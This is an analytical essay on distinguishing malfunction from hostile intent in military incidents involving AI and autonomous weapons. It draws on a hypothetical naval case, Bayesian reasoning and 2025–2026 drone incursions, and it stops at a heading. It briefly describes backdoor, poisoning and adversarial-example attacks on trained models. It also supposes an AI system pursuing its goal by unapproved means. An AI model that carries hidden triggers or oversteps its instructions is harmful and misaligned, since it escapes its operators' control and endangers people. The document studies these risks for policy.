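# Accident or attack? Telling malfunction from hostile intent in military incidents involving AI

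## Why a malfunction and an attack can look the same

Armed forces use AI software to steer uncrewed vehicles, recognize targets, sort intelligence and advise commanders. These systems fail on their own, and outsiders can also make them fail. When one does harm across a border, the injured state has to judge whether anyone intended it, usually without access to the machine and with its own forces on alert. A wrong judgment may lead the state to start a war over a software error, or to dismiss a real attack as an error and leave the attacker free to try again.

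Suppose an autonomous patrol vessel belonging to State A fires a missile at a frigate of State B in international waters and kills eleven sailors. Three hours later, A's defence ministry announces that the vessel malfunctioned, expresses regret and promises an inquiry. State B has radar tracks, recordings of radio signals, fragments of the missile and A's statement. The vessel has returned to A's naval base with its software and logs.

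### Four explanations

If the announcement is true, the shooting was an accident, meaning harm that the state operating the system did not intend, whatever the technical cause. (*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, to mean a malfunction of an AI system.) The vessel's software may have mistaken the frigate's radar for the guidance beam of an incoming missile, or a technician may have loaded settings meant for a firing range. A's engineers should then find sensor recordings from before the misreading, and perhaps similar false alarms in old test reports. A would not have moved ships into position beforehand, and would probably recall the sister vessels in a hurry.

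The failure may be an induced malfunction, meaning that someone else caused it on purpose by feeding the vessel false signals or corrupting the data behind its software. For A's government it is still an accident, since nobody there wanted it, but someone else is to blame. If State B retaliates against A, it may do what the saboteur wanted. Evidence of false signals might include the same position errors on other ships in the area and counterfeit signals in B's recordings. Corrupted data is harder to find because the corruption may have happened years earlier, at a contractor. B's own electronic-warfare crews are also possible suspects, since their interference may have caused the vessel to malfunction.

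A disguised attack is a deliberate act that the attacker stages or describes as an accident. Proof would come from orders, planning papers and intercepted conversations. Circumstances may hint at it, for instance if A issued its statement before its engineers could have examined anything. But a competent planner would choose a type of vessel with a record of faults and let the software fire in the ordinary way, so the radar tracks and missile fragments would look the same as after an accident.

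The remaining possibility is an unauthorized act by a subordinate, or by an AI system that exceeded its instructions. A local commander may have loosened the rules for opening fire, or the software may have pursued its assigned goal by a means that nobody had approved. Every component may have worked perfectly. The evidence would be settings on the vessel that differ from the orders sent by A's capital, and access records that show who changed them. A's government might still call it a malfunction, out of embarrassment or because its navy said it was one.

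A holds almost all the evidence that could separate these explanations, but A may not know the answer either. Its engineers can report a malfunction in good faith even if they have missed sabotage. Discovering sabotage carries its own risk, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A state that finds a compromise in an AI system may doubt whether its critical capabilities are reliable or would survive an attack, and if war seems close, that doubt can push its leaders to escalate deliberately.

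### Three questions

State B's investigators must establish what failed, who caused it, and whether they meant it. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) separate similar questions about autonomous cyber weapons: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. They insist that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another.

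One case Malik and colleagues discuss is NotPetya, self-spreading malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. It involved no AI. In 2020 US prosecutors indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, on forensic evidence that included code reused from earlier operations. Malik and colleagues think this settles whose system it was. But no public document shows who authorized the malware to spread beyond Ukraine, so it is unclear whether Russia wanted the worldwide damage or lost control of its weapon.

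Even people who were present may be unable to tell what failed. Jamming means drowning a radio or satellite navigation signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, so that it misjudges its position or surroundings. Airline crews, who are trained and have no reason to hide anything from an investigator, now encounter both. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency warns in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) that no cockpit alert shows which of the two is happening. Crews tend to notice jamming at once and spoofing later, but each can produce side effects that look like the other's, so the bulletin treats both as suspected causes, whatever the actual cause.

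AI may make it easier or harder to find out who caused a failure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves the question open for cyberattacks. Attackers would be harder to tell apart if many of them used similar AI tools, false-flag operations (attacks staged to look like someone else's) might become easier, and human operators leave fewer clues when AI carries out more of the attack. But AI can also help investigators combine scattered information, and an attacker that uses its own distinctive system may leave distinctive traces.

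Even if B proves that a transmitter on a third country's coast jammed the patrol vessel just before the shot, it still has to prove hostile intent. The transmitter's crew may have been shielding their own base from drones and never have heard of the vessel, in which case the jamming was deliberate but the eleven deaths were an accident.

### What AI adds

When a weapon without AI misfires, investigators can look for a fault such as a cracked valve or a short circuit. A trained model may have no faulty part to find. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and an engineer can replay the recorded input, get the same wrong answer and still be unable to explain it. Often the engineer cannot reproduce the failure, because it depended on a combination of light, sea state and radar clutter that the logs only partly captured. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed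 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) counts poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-guided weapons, and training data rarely covers situations like a confrontation with a rival navy.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) consider what this means for diplomacy. States usually clear up a misunderstanding by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. That is hard to do if the operator can neither explain the failure convincingly nor guarantee that it will not recur. The paper contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors had to distinguish two outwardly identical missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, only one of which the treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and either side's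 experts could check the reading, but no comparable instrument exists for a neural network.

Outsiders can also get at a learned system through its inputs, in ways that leave the hardware untouched. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, define the main methods:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a finished model misclassifies it or misbehaves. Altered stop signs that a vision system takes for speed limit signs are a well-known case.
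- In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts chosen examples, so that the trained model misbehaves.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a small square of white pixels in an image. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, so the model performs well until someone shows it the trigger.

The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without any attacker. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise separates unintended safety failures from intentional attacks on AI systems. Sorting failures by cause is a sensible way to organize defences, but State B starts from the effect. A model might misclassify a frigate because its training data was thin or because an attacker planted a trigger. The error can be the same in both cases, and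 researchers have only begun to test how well an investigator can tell the two causes apart.

Malik and colleagues point out that a deploying state can always determine internally what it authorized, while outsiders have to reconstruct it afterwards. Even an innocent state may refuse to share its records, because logs from the patrol vessel would reveal how far its sensors reach and how it picks targets. A frank account of the fault would also show rivals how to trigger it again.

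The captain of B's second frigate may have only a minute to decide whether to sink the next patrol vessel, and B's government perhaps a day before it must answer in public. Autonomous systems in command structures speed up fighting and leave fewer openings to de-escalate, according to *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation*, an article on the Australian defence site The Forge. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can take a few minutes to check whether accident or mischief caused an alarm, and that a rival who knows this can wait too. Hotlines and other confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons, can help give countries that time.

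### Why a denial moves nothing

State A has denied any hostile intent, and State B has to decide how much weight to give the denial. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides an exact answer. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, wrote it as R = PL, where P is the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence arrives and R is the odds afterwards. L, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops are reported moving to a border. An analyst who thinks the move is twice as likely before a war as in peacetime sets L at 2, which doubles the odds of war. When L is close to 1, the evidence is undiagnostic and the odds barely change.

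Suppose two states are estimating the probability that A attacked on purpose. State B, which has fought two wars with A, starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1). State C, a neighbour that trades with both, starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4). A then issues its denial. An innocent government would do this in, say, 98 cases out of 100, and a guilty one in perhaps 95, since a disguised attack is meant to pass for an accident. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) notes that accused states have frequently pleaded misunderstanding, misidentification or operational error. The likelihood ratio is 95/98, or about 0.97, so the denial lowers each state's estimate by about half a percentage point.

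Even if A is sincere, its denial is almost worthless as evidence, because a guilty government would issue one almost as readily as an innocent one. Silence would carry more weight. On the same figures, a guilty state stays silent in 5 cases out of 100 and an innocent one in 2, a ratio of 2.5, which would raise C's estimate from 20% to 38%. Every government therefore has a reason to issue a denial, even though it gains little by doing so.

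Evidence tells us more when a guilty state would be less likely to supply it. Suppose A hands over the vessel's complete logs and lets B's engineers test an identical vessel. Many innocent states would refuse to expose their secrets, so put the chance of this at 40% if A is innocent and 10% if A is guilty. The likelihood ratio is then 10/40, or 0.25, which favors innocence. If A refuses, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which is fairly weak evidence of guilt because innocent states refuse so often. All these figures are illustrative, and multiplying the ratios for the denial and the handover assumes that the two are independent, both if A is guilty and if A is innocent.

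| Estimated probability that A attacked on purpose | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|
| Before any statement | 80% | 20% |
| After the denial | 79.5% | 19.5% |
| After the denial, if A then opens its records | 49% | 6% |
| After the denial, if A then refuses | 85% | 27% |

After the denial, B believes that A attacked and C believes that it did not, though both have the same facts and neither has reasoned badly. When A opens its records, both become much less suspicious, but B still sees a 50% chance of an attack, while C sees a 6% chance and is nearly sure it was an accident. B's odds remain sixteen times C's in every row because both states multiply their odds by the same ratio. To bring B down to 6% as well, A would need two more disclosures as strong as the first.

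That is the favourable case, in which both states interpret the evidence the same way. Zlotnick warned that an analyst's trust in a report depends on what the analyst already believes, citing Cuban refugees who claimed in 1962 to have seen missiles. Analysts who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe. State B, convinced of A's guilt, may similarly suspect that the logs are forged. If it thinks a guilty A would produce a convincing fake in 30 cases out of 100, its likelihood ratio for the handover is 30/40, and its estimate of the probability that A is guilty falls only to 74%.

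Zlotnick discussed another complication, catch-all hypotheses. "A did not intend it" is one, because it covers accidents, induced malfunctions and unauthorized acts, which predict different evidence. Suppose B's recordings contain counterfeit navigation signals. Leaving unauthorized acts aside, such signals might appear by coincidence in 5% of ordinary accidents, and in 90% of malfunctions induced by outsiders. They might also appear in 30% of disguised attacks, because A could transmit them itself as an alibi. If a state believes sabotage by outsiders accounts for one in twenty of the incidents A did not intend, the likelihood ratio of attack to no intent is about 3.2, and the state grows more suspicious of A. If it believes the share is one in two, the ratio is about 0.6 and it grows less suspicious.

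## Drones that strayed into NATO countries, 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, several European governments have faced State B's problem in real incidents. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland that month, and in 2026 Ukrainian drones on their way to targets in Russia entered Finland and all three Baltic states. As far as is publicly known, these were simple aircraft with little or no AI. But they steer themselves, and an outsider with a radio transmitter can make them malfunction. The governments therefore had to work out whether these were accidents, induced malfunctions or disguised attacks.

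### How a false signal moves a drone

A long-range attack drone follows a list of stored coordinates, called waypoints, so its autopilot needs a steady supply of position fixes. Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver compares the broadcast time with its own clock. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. For satellite i at position sᵢ, the measured distance is

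ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the drone's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. Position has three coordinates, which makes four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them.

The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground with roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, so even a small jammer can drown them out. What a jammed drone does next depends on its programming. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expected it to land or fly back towards its starting point. Ash Alexander-Cooper of the counter-drone company Dedrone said that Russia now programs some drones with the target as their "home", so jamming does not stop them.

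A spoofer broadcasts imitation satellite signals, slightly stronger than the real ones, with the delays that a receiver somewhere else would measure. Suppose a drone is flying due north along a planned line and false signals shift its computed position 10 km to the east. The autopilot steers west until the computed position is back on the line, which puts the drone itself 10 km west of the line. If the false offset keeps growing, say at 15 metres per second, the drone drifts further west at that speed, or 27 km in half an hour, while the positions in its log would all be on the planned line.

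A cruder spoofer broadcasts one fixed false location over a wide area. Every receiver in range reports that location as the drone's position, however far the drone flies. The autopilot calculates the bearing from there to the next waypoint and holds it. Drones with the same waypoints would all fly in the same wrong direction.

Antennas with several elements help against both jamming and spoofing. A computer can compare how a signal arrives at each element and cancel whatever comes from the direction of the interfering transmitter. Russia fits such antennas to its Geran attack drones, according to Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors*, but the Gerbera, a cheap decoy, probably has a basic antenna that is easy to disrupt.

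Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure changes in speed and direction, and a computer adds these to the last known position. Errors accumulate along the way. An accelerometer that is off by a thousandth of gravity puts the drone about 1.8 km out after ten minutes. If the starting position was false, the later positions will be wrong as well. Image matching avoids these errors by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Radio interference cannot corrupt the camera images, but the method works poorly over open water, in fog and over fresh snow, all of which are common around the Gulf of Finland.

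Diverting a drone with false satellite signals is much easier than steering it to a chosen target. A defender who wants a drone to miss a port only has to make it miscalculate its position, and almost any large error will do. To make the drone hit a fuel depot in a neighbouring country, the defender has to track it, know or guess its waypoints (since the autopilot corrects its course relative to them), and keep adjusting the false signals without the receiver losing them. The transmitter also needs a line of sight to the drone, which limits its range to about 64 km if it is on a 30-metre mast and the drone is flying at 100 metres. Beyond that range, the receiver may pick up the real satellites again, and the drone may turn back towards its route.

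### Poland, September 2025

Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large attack on western Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down three or four of them, and nobody died. Polish authorities first reported 19 violations of their airspace. Prime Minister Donald Tusk then put the number at 21 (Liang, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, 2025), and in November a Polish general, Maciej Klisz, put it at 23 (UNITED24 Media, *Absolutely Real Threat*, 2025). The articles disagree about what damaged a house in the village of Wyryki. Liang thinks the debris probably came from a NATO missile, while UNITED24 Media cites a police finding that it came from a Russian drone.

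Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones lacked the range to get there. The chief of Belarus's general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, blamed jamming by both Russia and Ukraine. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because drones without the range to reach Poland could not have strayed there. The foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion a deliberate and coordinated strike. Ukraine's military intelligence agency told Reuters (2025) that Russia wanted to test NATO's response and wear down support for Ukraine. President Trump said that the drones might have ended up in Poland by mistake. Alexus Grynkewich, the American general who commands NATO's forces in Europe, said that the alliance did not yet know whether the incursion was deliberate.

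Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, said that one or two drones could be a technical malfunction, but 19 could not. That argument assumes that drones stray independently of one another. If Russia launched 400 in a night and each independently had a 1% chance of straying into Poland, about four would typically do so, and 19 or more would stray less than once in ten million nights. But drones that share a design and a route, and receive the same false navigation signals, do not stray independently. If one spoofer can divert a group of twenty, 19 strays are hardly more surprising than one.

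I find the history more persuasive than the arithmetic.

The Associated Press counted at least 35,698 attack drones that Russia had fired at Ukraine since January, and in that time no NATO country had had several drones enter its airspace at once. Meduza notes that Gerbera drones had strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, but never on this scale. If Ukrainian jamming alone could send 20 drones into Poland, a similar incursion would probably have happened earlier in the year.

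How far the drones flew into Poland is weaker evidence against jamming than it seems. Ukraine's intelligence agency ruled out its own jamming because some drones flew up to 100 km into the country, far beyond the range of its equipment. (The Associated Press put the deepest fragments at 554 km, which is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian figure and would be most of the way across a country less than 700 km wide.) But a jammer's range limits only where it can throw a drone off course, and the drone can then keep flying until it runs out of fuel. The depth does suggest that the drones didn't recover after leaving the jammed area, although a drone with a working receiver should have.

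Withington argued that drones on inertial navigation could have flown that far only if Russia had given them a mission in Poland. That conclusion follows if their last position fix was correct, but spoofing would have made the fix wrong. Ukraine also had a stake in the answer, because the alternative explanation was that its own defences had pushed Russian drones into an ally's territory. Outsiders cannot easily check how far Ukraine's jammers reach.

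Tusk said most of the drones came from Belarus. This makes Ukrainian jamming a less obvious cause but doesn't rule it out, because a Gerbera that loses its way over northern Ukraine can cross a corner of Belarus before it reaches Poland. Muraveiko said that Belarusian forces had shot down some of the stray drones and had exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania. Warning Poland would be odd if Belarus were knowingly helping with a secret attack, but Moscow may have told Minsk nothing, and a test of NATO's reactions would still work if Poland had a few minutes' notice.

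The type of drone is consistent with both an accident and a deliberate probe. *Moscow downplays drone incursion on Poland* (Baev, 2025) puts the price of a Gerbera at $3,000 to $5,000 and describes its electronics as so basic that Ukrainian jammers neutralize it easily. Ukraine's intelligence agency took the use of these decoys as a sign that Russia had not meant to hit anything. But the drone a planner would choose for a harmless probe is also the one most likely to stray, and Gerberas often make up half of a large Russian attack anyway.

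In November, Klisz said that several of the drones had carried explosives, including some of the supposed decoys. Baev, writing within a week of the incursion, had believed that they carried none. Explosives make it less likely that this was a careful probe designed to hurt nobody. An ordinary attack on Ukraine that went astray would explain them, as would a planner who cared little about casualties.

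Baev thinks an accident was unlikely to fall so close to the start of Zapad-2025, a joint Russian and Belarusian military exercise that opened on 12 September. But observers choose the significant date after the event, and the incursion would also have looked deliberate if the drones had arrived during a NATO summit or a round of peace talks. Baev also reads an attack on the Lviv region the same night as cover for the incursion. However, that attack brought Russian drones close to the Polish border, where a navigation error is most likely to take them into Poland.

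According to *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, social media accounts known for spreading Russian disinformation were predicting a Ukrainian "provocation" on the Belarusian border before the drones arrived. If someone had tipped them off, their predictions would be the strongest evidence that the incursion was deliberate. Judging whether that happened would require knowing how often the same accounts had predicted provocations that never came. The institute also found that Russia had left some of its largest disinformation networks idle, which is a little surprising if it had planned the incursion.

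Baev regards the incursion as a test of NATO but concludes that nobody can disprove the Russian claim of an accident. That seems right. The number of drones, compared with months without anything similar, makes a deliberate probe more likely, but most of the other clues fit a mass navigation error about as well. The waypoints that Russian crews loaded before launch would nearly settle the question. They are in Russian mission files and perhaps in the memory of an intact wreck.

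### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states and Finland

Most of the drones that strayed into NATO countries in 2026 were Ukrainian. Ukraine was sending more and more drones to attack Russia's Baltic ports, on routes that pass close to Latvia, Estonia and Finland. A Ukrainian drone had also crashed in Estonia in August 2025. The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025) quotes the head of Estonia's security service, who suspected Russian jamming.

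*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) describes a drone that crashed in Lithuania on 23 March, probably on its way to the oil terminal at Primorsk. Lithuanian radar did not detect it. On 25 March one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Both may have been heading for the port of Ust-Luga. Several more crashed in south-eastern Finland on 29 March. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, had confirmed they were Ukrainian. Kyiv replied that it had not directed them towards Finland and that Russian electronic warfare was a possible cause.

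On 7 May two drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said that the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, had lost her trust and the public's, and Sprūds resigned on 10 May. The same day Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, acknowledged that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia" (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*).

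Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia reroutes Ukrainian drones towards Europe. Russia certainly tries to divert drones away from its ports, as any country under attack would, but the sentence doesn't show that it steers them into Latvia. Sybiha had claimed in the spring that Russia deliberately sends the drones towards the Baltic states to exploit the incidents for propaganda, and said that Ukrainian intelligence had data to prove it. Ukraine has an obvious interest in this explanation, because it shifts the blame for a Ukrainian weapon to Moscow.

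Some circumstances suggest that Russia steered the drones. Russia spoofs signals near these borders. The Estonian Defence Forces reported heavy Russian jamming and spoofing when a Romanian F-16 shot down a probably Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May (*Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*, 2026), and the drone had come from Russian airspace. Rēzekne is close enough to Russia for a transmitter at the border to have had a line of sight to the drones. According to Gayle and Schultz's *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace* (2026), countries in the region suspect that Russia reprograms the drones to divide the alliance. A power plant and a fuel depot also look like targets that someone might choose. But Ukraine builds these drones to hit fuel depots, and if any of them carried a camera that searches for storage tanks in the last seconds of flight, it could have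 picked out the tanks at Rēzekne without Russian help.

The evidence against steering is stronger. Kohv, in *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, considers claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and thinks that disrupted navigation explains most cases. The head of Estonian military intelligence, Ants Kiviselg, made a similar point in 2025, saying in TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* that the jamming was meant to protect Russian infrastructure and was not aimed at Estonia or NATO. The drones' behaviour fits this explanation. Several came down in lakes and fields. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* that about a dozen drones approached Estonia on 1 September during a Ukrainian attack. One headed for the city of Narva but turned back towards Russia before it reached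 the border, although someone able to steer it would presumably have sent it on to the city. Half an hour later, another crossed into the south-east of Estonia.

If Kohv and Kiviselg are right, most of these cases are induced malfunctions, in which Russia made the drones fail on purpose to protect its ports, but neither Russia nor Ukraine wanted them in Latvia. Sybiha's explanation would make them disguised attacks that Russia carried out with Ukrainian weapons, though the wreckage would look the same either way.

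The incursions continued through the autumn. On 11 November at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states. One of the alerts covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone that returned without identifying it (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

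By early December Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace on 12 different days, including six drones that fell on Estonian territory. According to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), he said the possible causes were human or technical errors in setting routes and the effects of Russian air defences. Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's assurance that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia, since it had sent thousands against targets nearby and most of the strays had stayed for only minutes. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed. Sikorski had also relied on a count of drones, but to argue for intent. Both arguments can be reasonable, because a count is weak evidence unless one knows how many other drones flew past without straying.

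The Estonian tally also bears on the Polish case. Hardly anyone outside Russia thinks that Ukraine meant to send drones into Estonia, yet on days when any arrived, there were more than three on average. This weakens the argument that several drones arriving at once must be deliberate, though it doesn't prove that navigation errors could have put 20 into Poland in one night.

Russia, the drones' intended target, rejects Herem's account and refuses to treat the strays as accidents. On 23 November its foreign ministry accused Estonia, where the strays fell, of quietly opening its airspace to Ukrainian drones and said it had objective evidence, according to the state outlet RT's *МИД России обвинил Эстонию в пропуске украинских дронов для атак* (2026). A week later Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said Russia would take Estonia's "hostile actions" into account in its military planning,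 according to RIA Novosti's *Россия учтет в военном планировании враждебные действия Эстонии* (2026).

Kohv calls the accusation implausible because a NATO member could not make such an arrangement without the alliance's consent. That reply is not very strong, since a government can ignore the drones without making any arrangement. Better evidence against the accusation is that Estonia has scrambled fighters against the drones and that one of them hit an Estonian power plant. The physical evidence does not help much. Herem said that the surviving parts had not contradicted Ukraine's account, while Kommersant's *Беспилотники ВСУ попали в воздушное пространство Эстонии 39 раз за 12 дней* (2026) reports the minister as saying that the debris could not prove the opposite. If the second version is accurate, the lack of contrary evidence barely supports Ukraine's account.

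The drone that reached Krabi, in southern Estonia, on 11 November is the case that best fits Russia's accusation. It had flown over Lithuania and Latvia first, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for it. Its path would look the same whether it was following a planned route through the Baltic states or a spoofer had locked it onto a wrong heading.

### A Russian drone over Lithuania

On the night of 15 September 2026, NATO jets shot down a drone between Kaunas and Kaišiadorys in Lithuania. It was a Russian Gerbera, the same model that had entered Poland a year earlier, and it carried an explosive device. President Gitanas Nausėda said that, based on preliminary information, Russia had sent it to attack Ukraine and Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026).

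Russia's defenders had offered the same explanation for Poland, and Poland and Ukraine had rejected it. It is fairly credible coming from Nausėda, whose government supports Ukraine and gains nothing by excusing Russia. It also weakens part of Ukraine's case about Poland. The drone came down more than 300 km from the nearest point in Ukraine. If Nausėda is right, a Gerbera can lose its way near Ukraine and fly much further than the 100 km that Ukrainian intelligence treated as proof that jamming was not the cause. But only one drone entered Lithuania, so the incident doesn't weaken the argument that too many drones entered Poland for it to have been an accident.

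### How governments responded

Poland treated the incursion as hostile, but it and its allies chose measures that did not require proof of hostile intent. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which commits the allies to talk when one of them feels threatened. It also took the matter to the UN Security Council. Two days after the incursion, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defence along its eastern flank. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless and unacceptable whatever Russia had intended.

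The Baltic governments mostly blamed Russia for the Ukrainian drones, reasoning that Ukraine was defending itself, as Hyndle-Hussein and colleagues observed in March. Lithuania investigated its first crash jointly with Ukraine, a kind of access that State A would never have given State B. In Latvia, the country's own defence minister suffered the political consequences. But on 25 November, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that Estonia would not let Ukraine use its territory or airspace for strikes and that it had told Kyiv so, according to Lenta.ru's *Украинские дроны проигнорировали предупреждение Эстонии* (2026).

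Estonia had also asked Ukraine for technical changes. According to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026), Hanno Pevkur, Herem's predecessor, proposed different routes and "kill switches" that would destroy a drone once it left its course. Changing the routes should help against any kind of error. An automatic kill switch would not trigger if spoofing kept the drone's computed position on the planned line, even if the drone was 30 km off course. The switch would need a second source of position, such as a camera, or an operator who can see the drone and still has a radio link to it.

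Governments have also become more willing to shoot down drones. NATO jets shot down their first drone over Estonia in May 2026 and their first over Lithuania in September, and Romania has shot down several since July. Herem explained in Daily Baltic's *Herem calls for more detailed air threat alerts* (2026) that a low-flying drone may have houses or people behind it, that firing near the Russian border could be unsafe, and that sleet and a small heat signature make the drone hard to hit. But a pilot who is allowed to shoot down any intruding drone does not have to decide within minutes who sent it or why.

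Several things kept these incidents from leading to war. The drones killed nobody in the host countries, which Höller attributes mostly to luck. They carried no crew, so a state could destroy one without killing the other side's soldiers. When the drones were Ukrainian, Ukraine admitted it, and it had good reason to avoid harming the countries that were arming it. A death would not necessarily have led to war either. In November 2022 a Ukrainian air defence missile fell on the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people, and Poland did not retaliate.

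NATO's restraint toward Russian drones had more to do with the danger of misjudging intent. NATO members did not want to fight a nuclear power over a few cheap decoys that might have strayed off course, and Kohv sees little sign that Russia wants a conventional war with NATO. Doubt about intent may have made it easier for both sides to hold back.

### How much AI the drones carried

AI probably had very little to do with these strays. A Gerbera's autopilot follows stored waypoints using ordinary satellite navigation, a kind of automation that long predates modern AI, and the drone's low price leaves little room for anything more advanced. Ukraine does have more advanced systems. Its security service said that in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks, AI partly piloted the drones along a planned route if they lost their signal. None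 of the possible causes Herem lists for the Estonian strays is specific to AI.

More AI in navigation would probably mean fewer stray drones. A trained model that matches camera images to a map doesn't need radio signals that can be jammed, and both countries have a strong military reason to adopt it. But it can mistake one stretch of forest or coastline for another, and an investigator would then have to explain an error inside the model instead of looking for a transmitter. Jamming would also become a less believable excuse. Poland gave Russia little benefit of the doubt even for a decoy with a basic antenna, and it would have given less for a drone that navigates by camera.

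## The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022, and the law on mistaken attacks

On 9 March 2022 a supersonic cruise missile from India flew into Pakistan and crashed less than seven minutes after Pakistan first saw it on radar. Both countries have nuclear weapons. India said it had fired the missile by accident, and Pakistan had to accept or reject that claim without being able to check it. AI played no part in the incident. The missile was a BrahMos, which India developed with Russia and which flies along stored waypoints. But Pakistan would face the same choice if a trained model had fired the missile.

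### What Pakistan saw

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and public clues. Pakistan's air force picked up the missile at 18:43:43 local time, 104 km inside India near Sirsa, flying south-west at Mach 2.5 to 3. After 70 to 80 km it turned north-west. It crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near Mian Channu at 18:50:29, after 124 km over Pakistan. It damaged civilian property but injured nobody. India had not warned air traffic, and several airliners were flying close to the missile's path.

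Pakistan's radar track was probably incomplete, although its officers called their response perfect. The officers thought the missile was launched from around Sirsa. Indian officials said it came from near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa, which the Federation of American Scientists finds more credible because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. A BrahMos covers 175 km in a little over three minutes, so Pakistan would have missed about a third of the flight. Pakistan's figures are also hard to reconcile. Flying 124 km in 3 minutes 44 seconds means an average speed of about 550 metres per second, which is less than Mach 2. The missile may have slowed as it came down, or the track may have been imprecise.

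Pakistan may also have misjudged where the missile was going. Its officers thought India had aimed the missile at an Indian firing range at Mahajan and it had then veered off, which would look like a malfunction. Indian defence sources said it had followed the trajectory it would have flown in a war, although "certain factors" kept any pre-set target out of danger. The Federation of American Scientists infers that the crew may have loaded wartime waypoints without a final target. If so, the missile flew much as it would have in an attack, and Pakistan would have had more reason for alarm if it had tracked the missile more accurately.

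Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down, and its officers explained that different rules apply in peacetime. Its air defence centre grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours, and frontline bases reportedly stayed on high alert until 14 March. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. The Wire reported that a lawyer for the Indian government told a court a year later that the misfire could have led to war, though he was defending an officer's dismissal and had a reason to stress how serious the misfire was.

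### India's changing account

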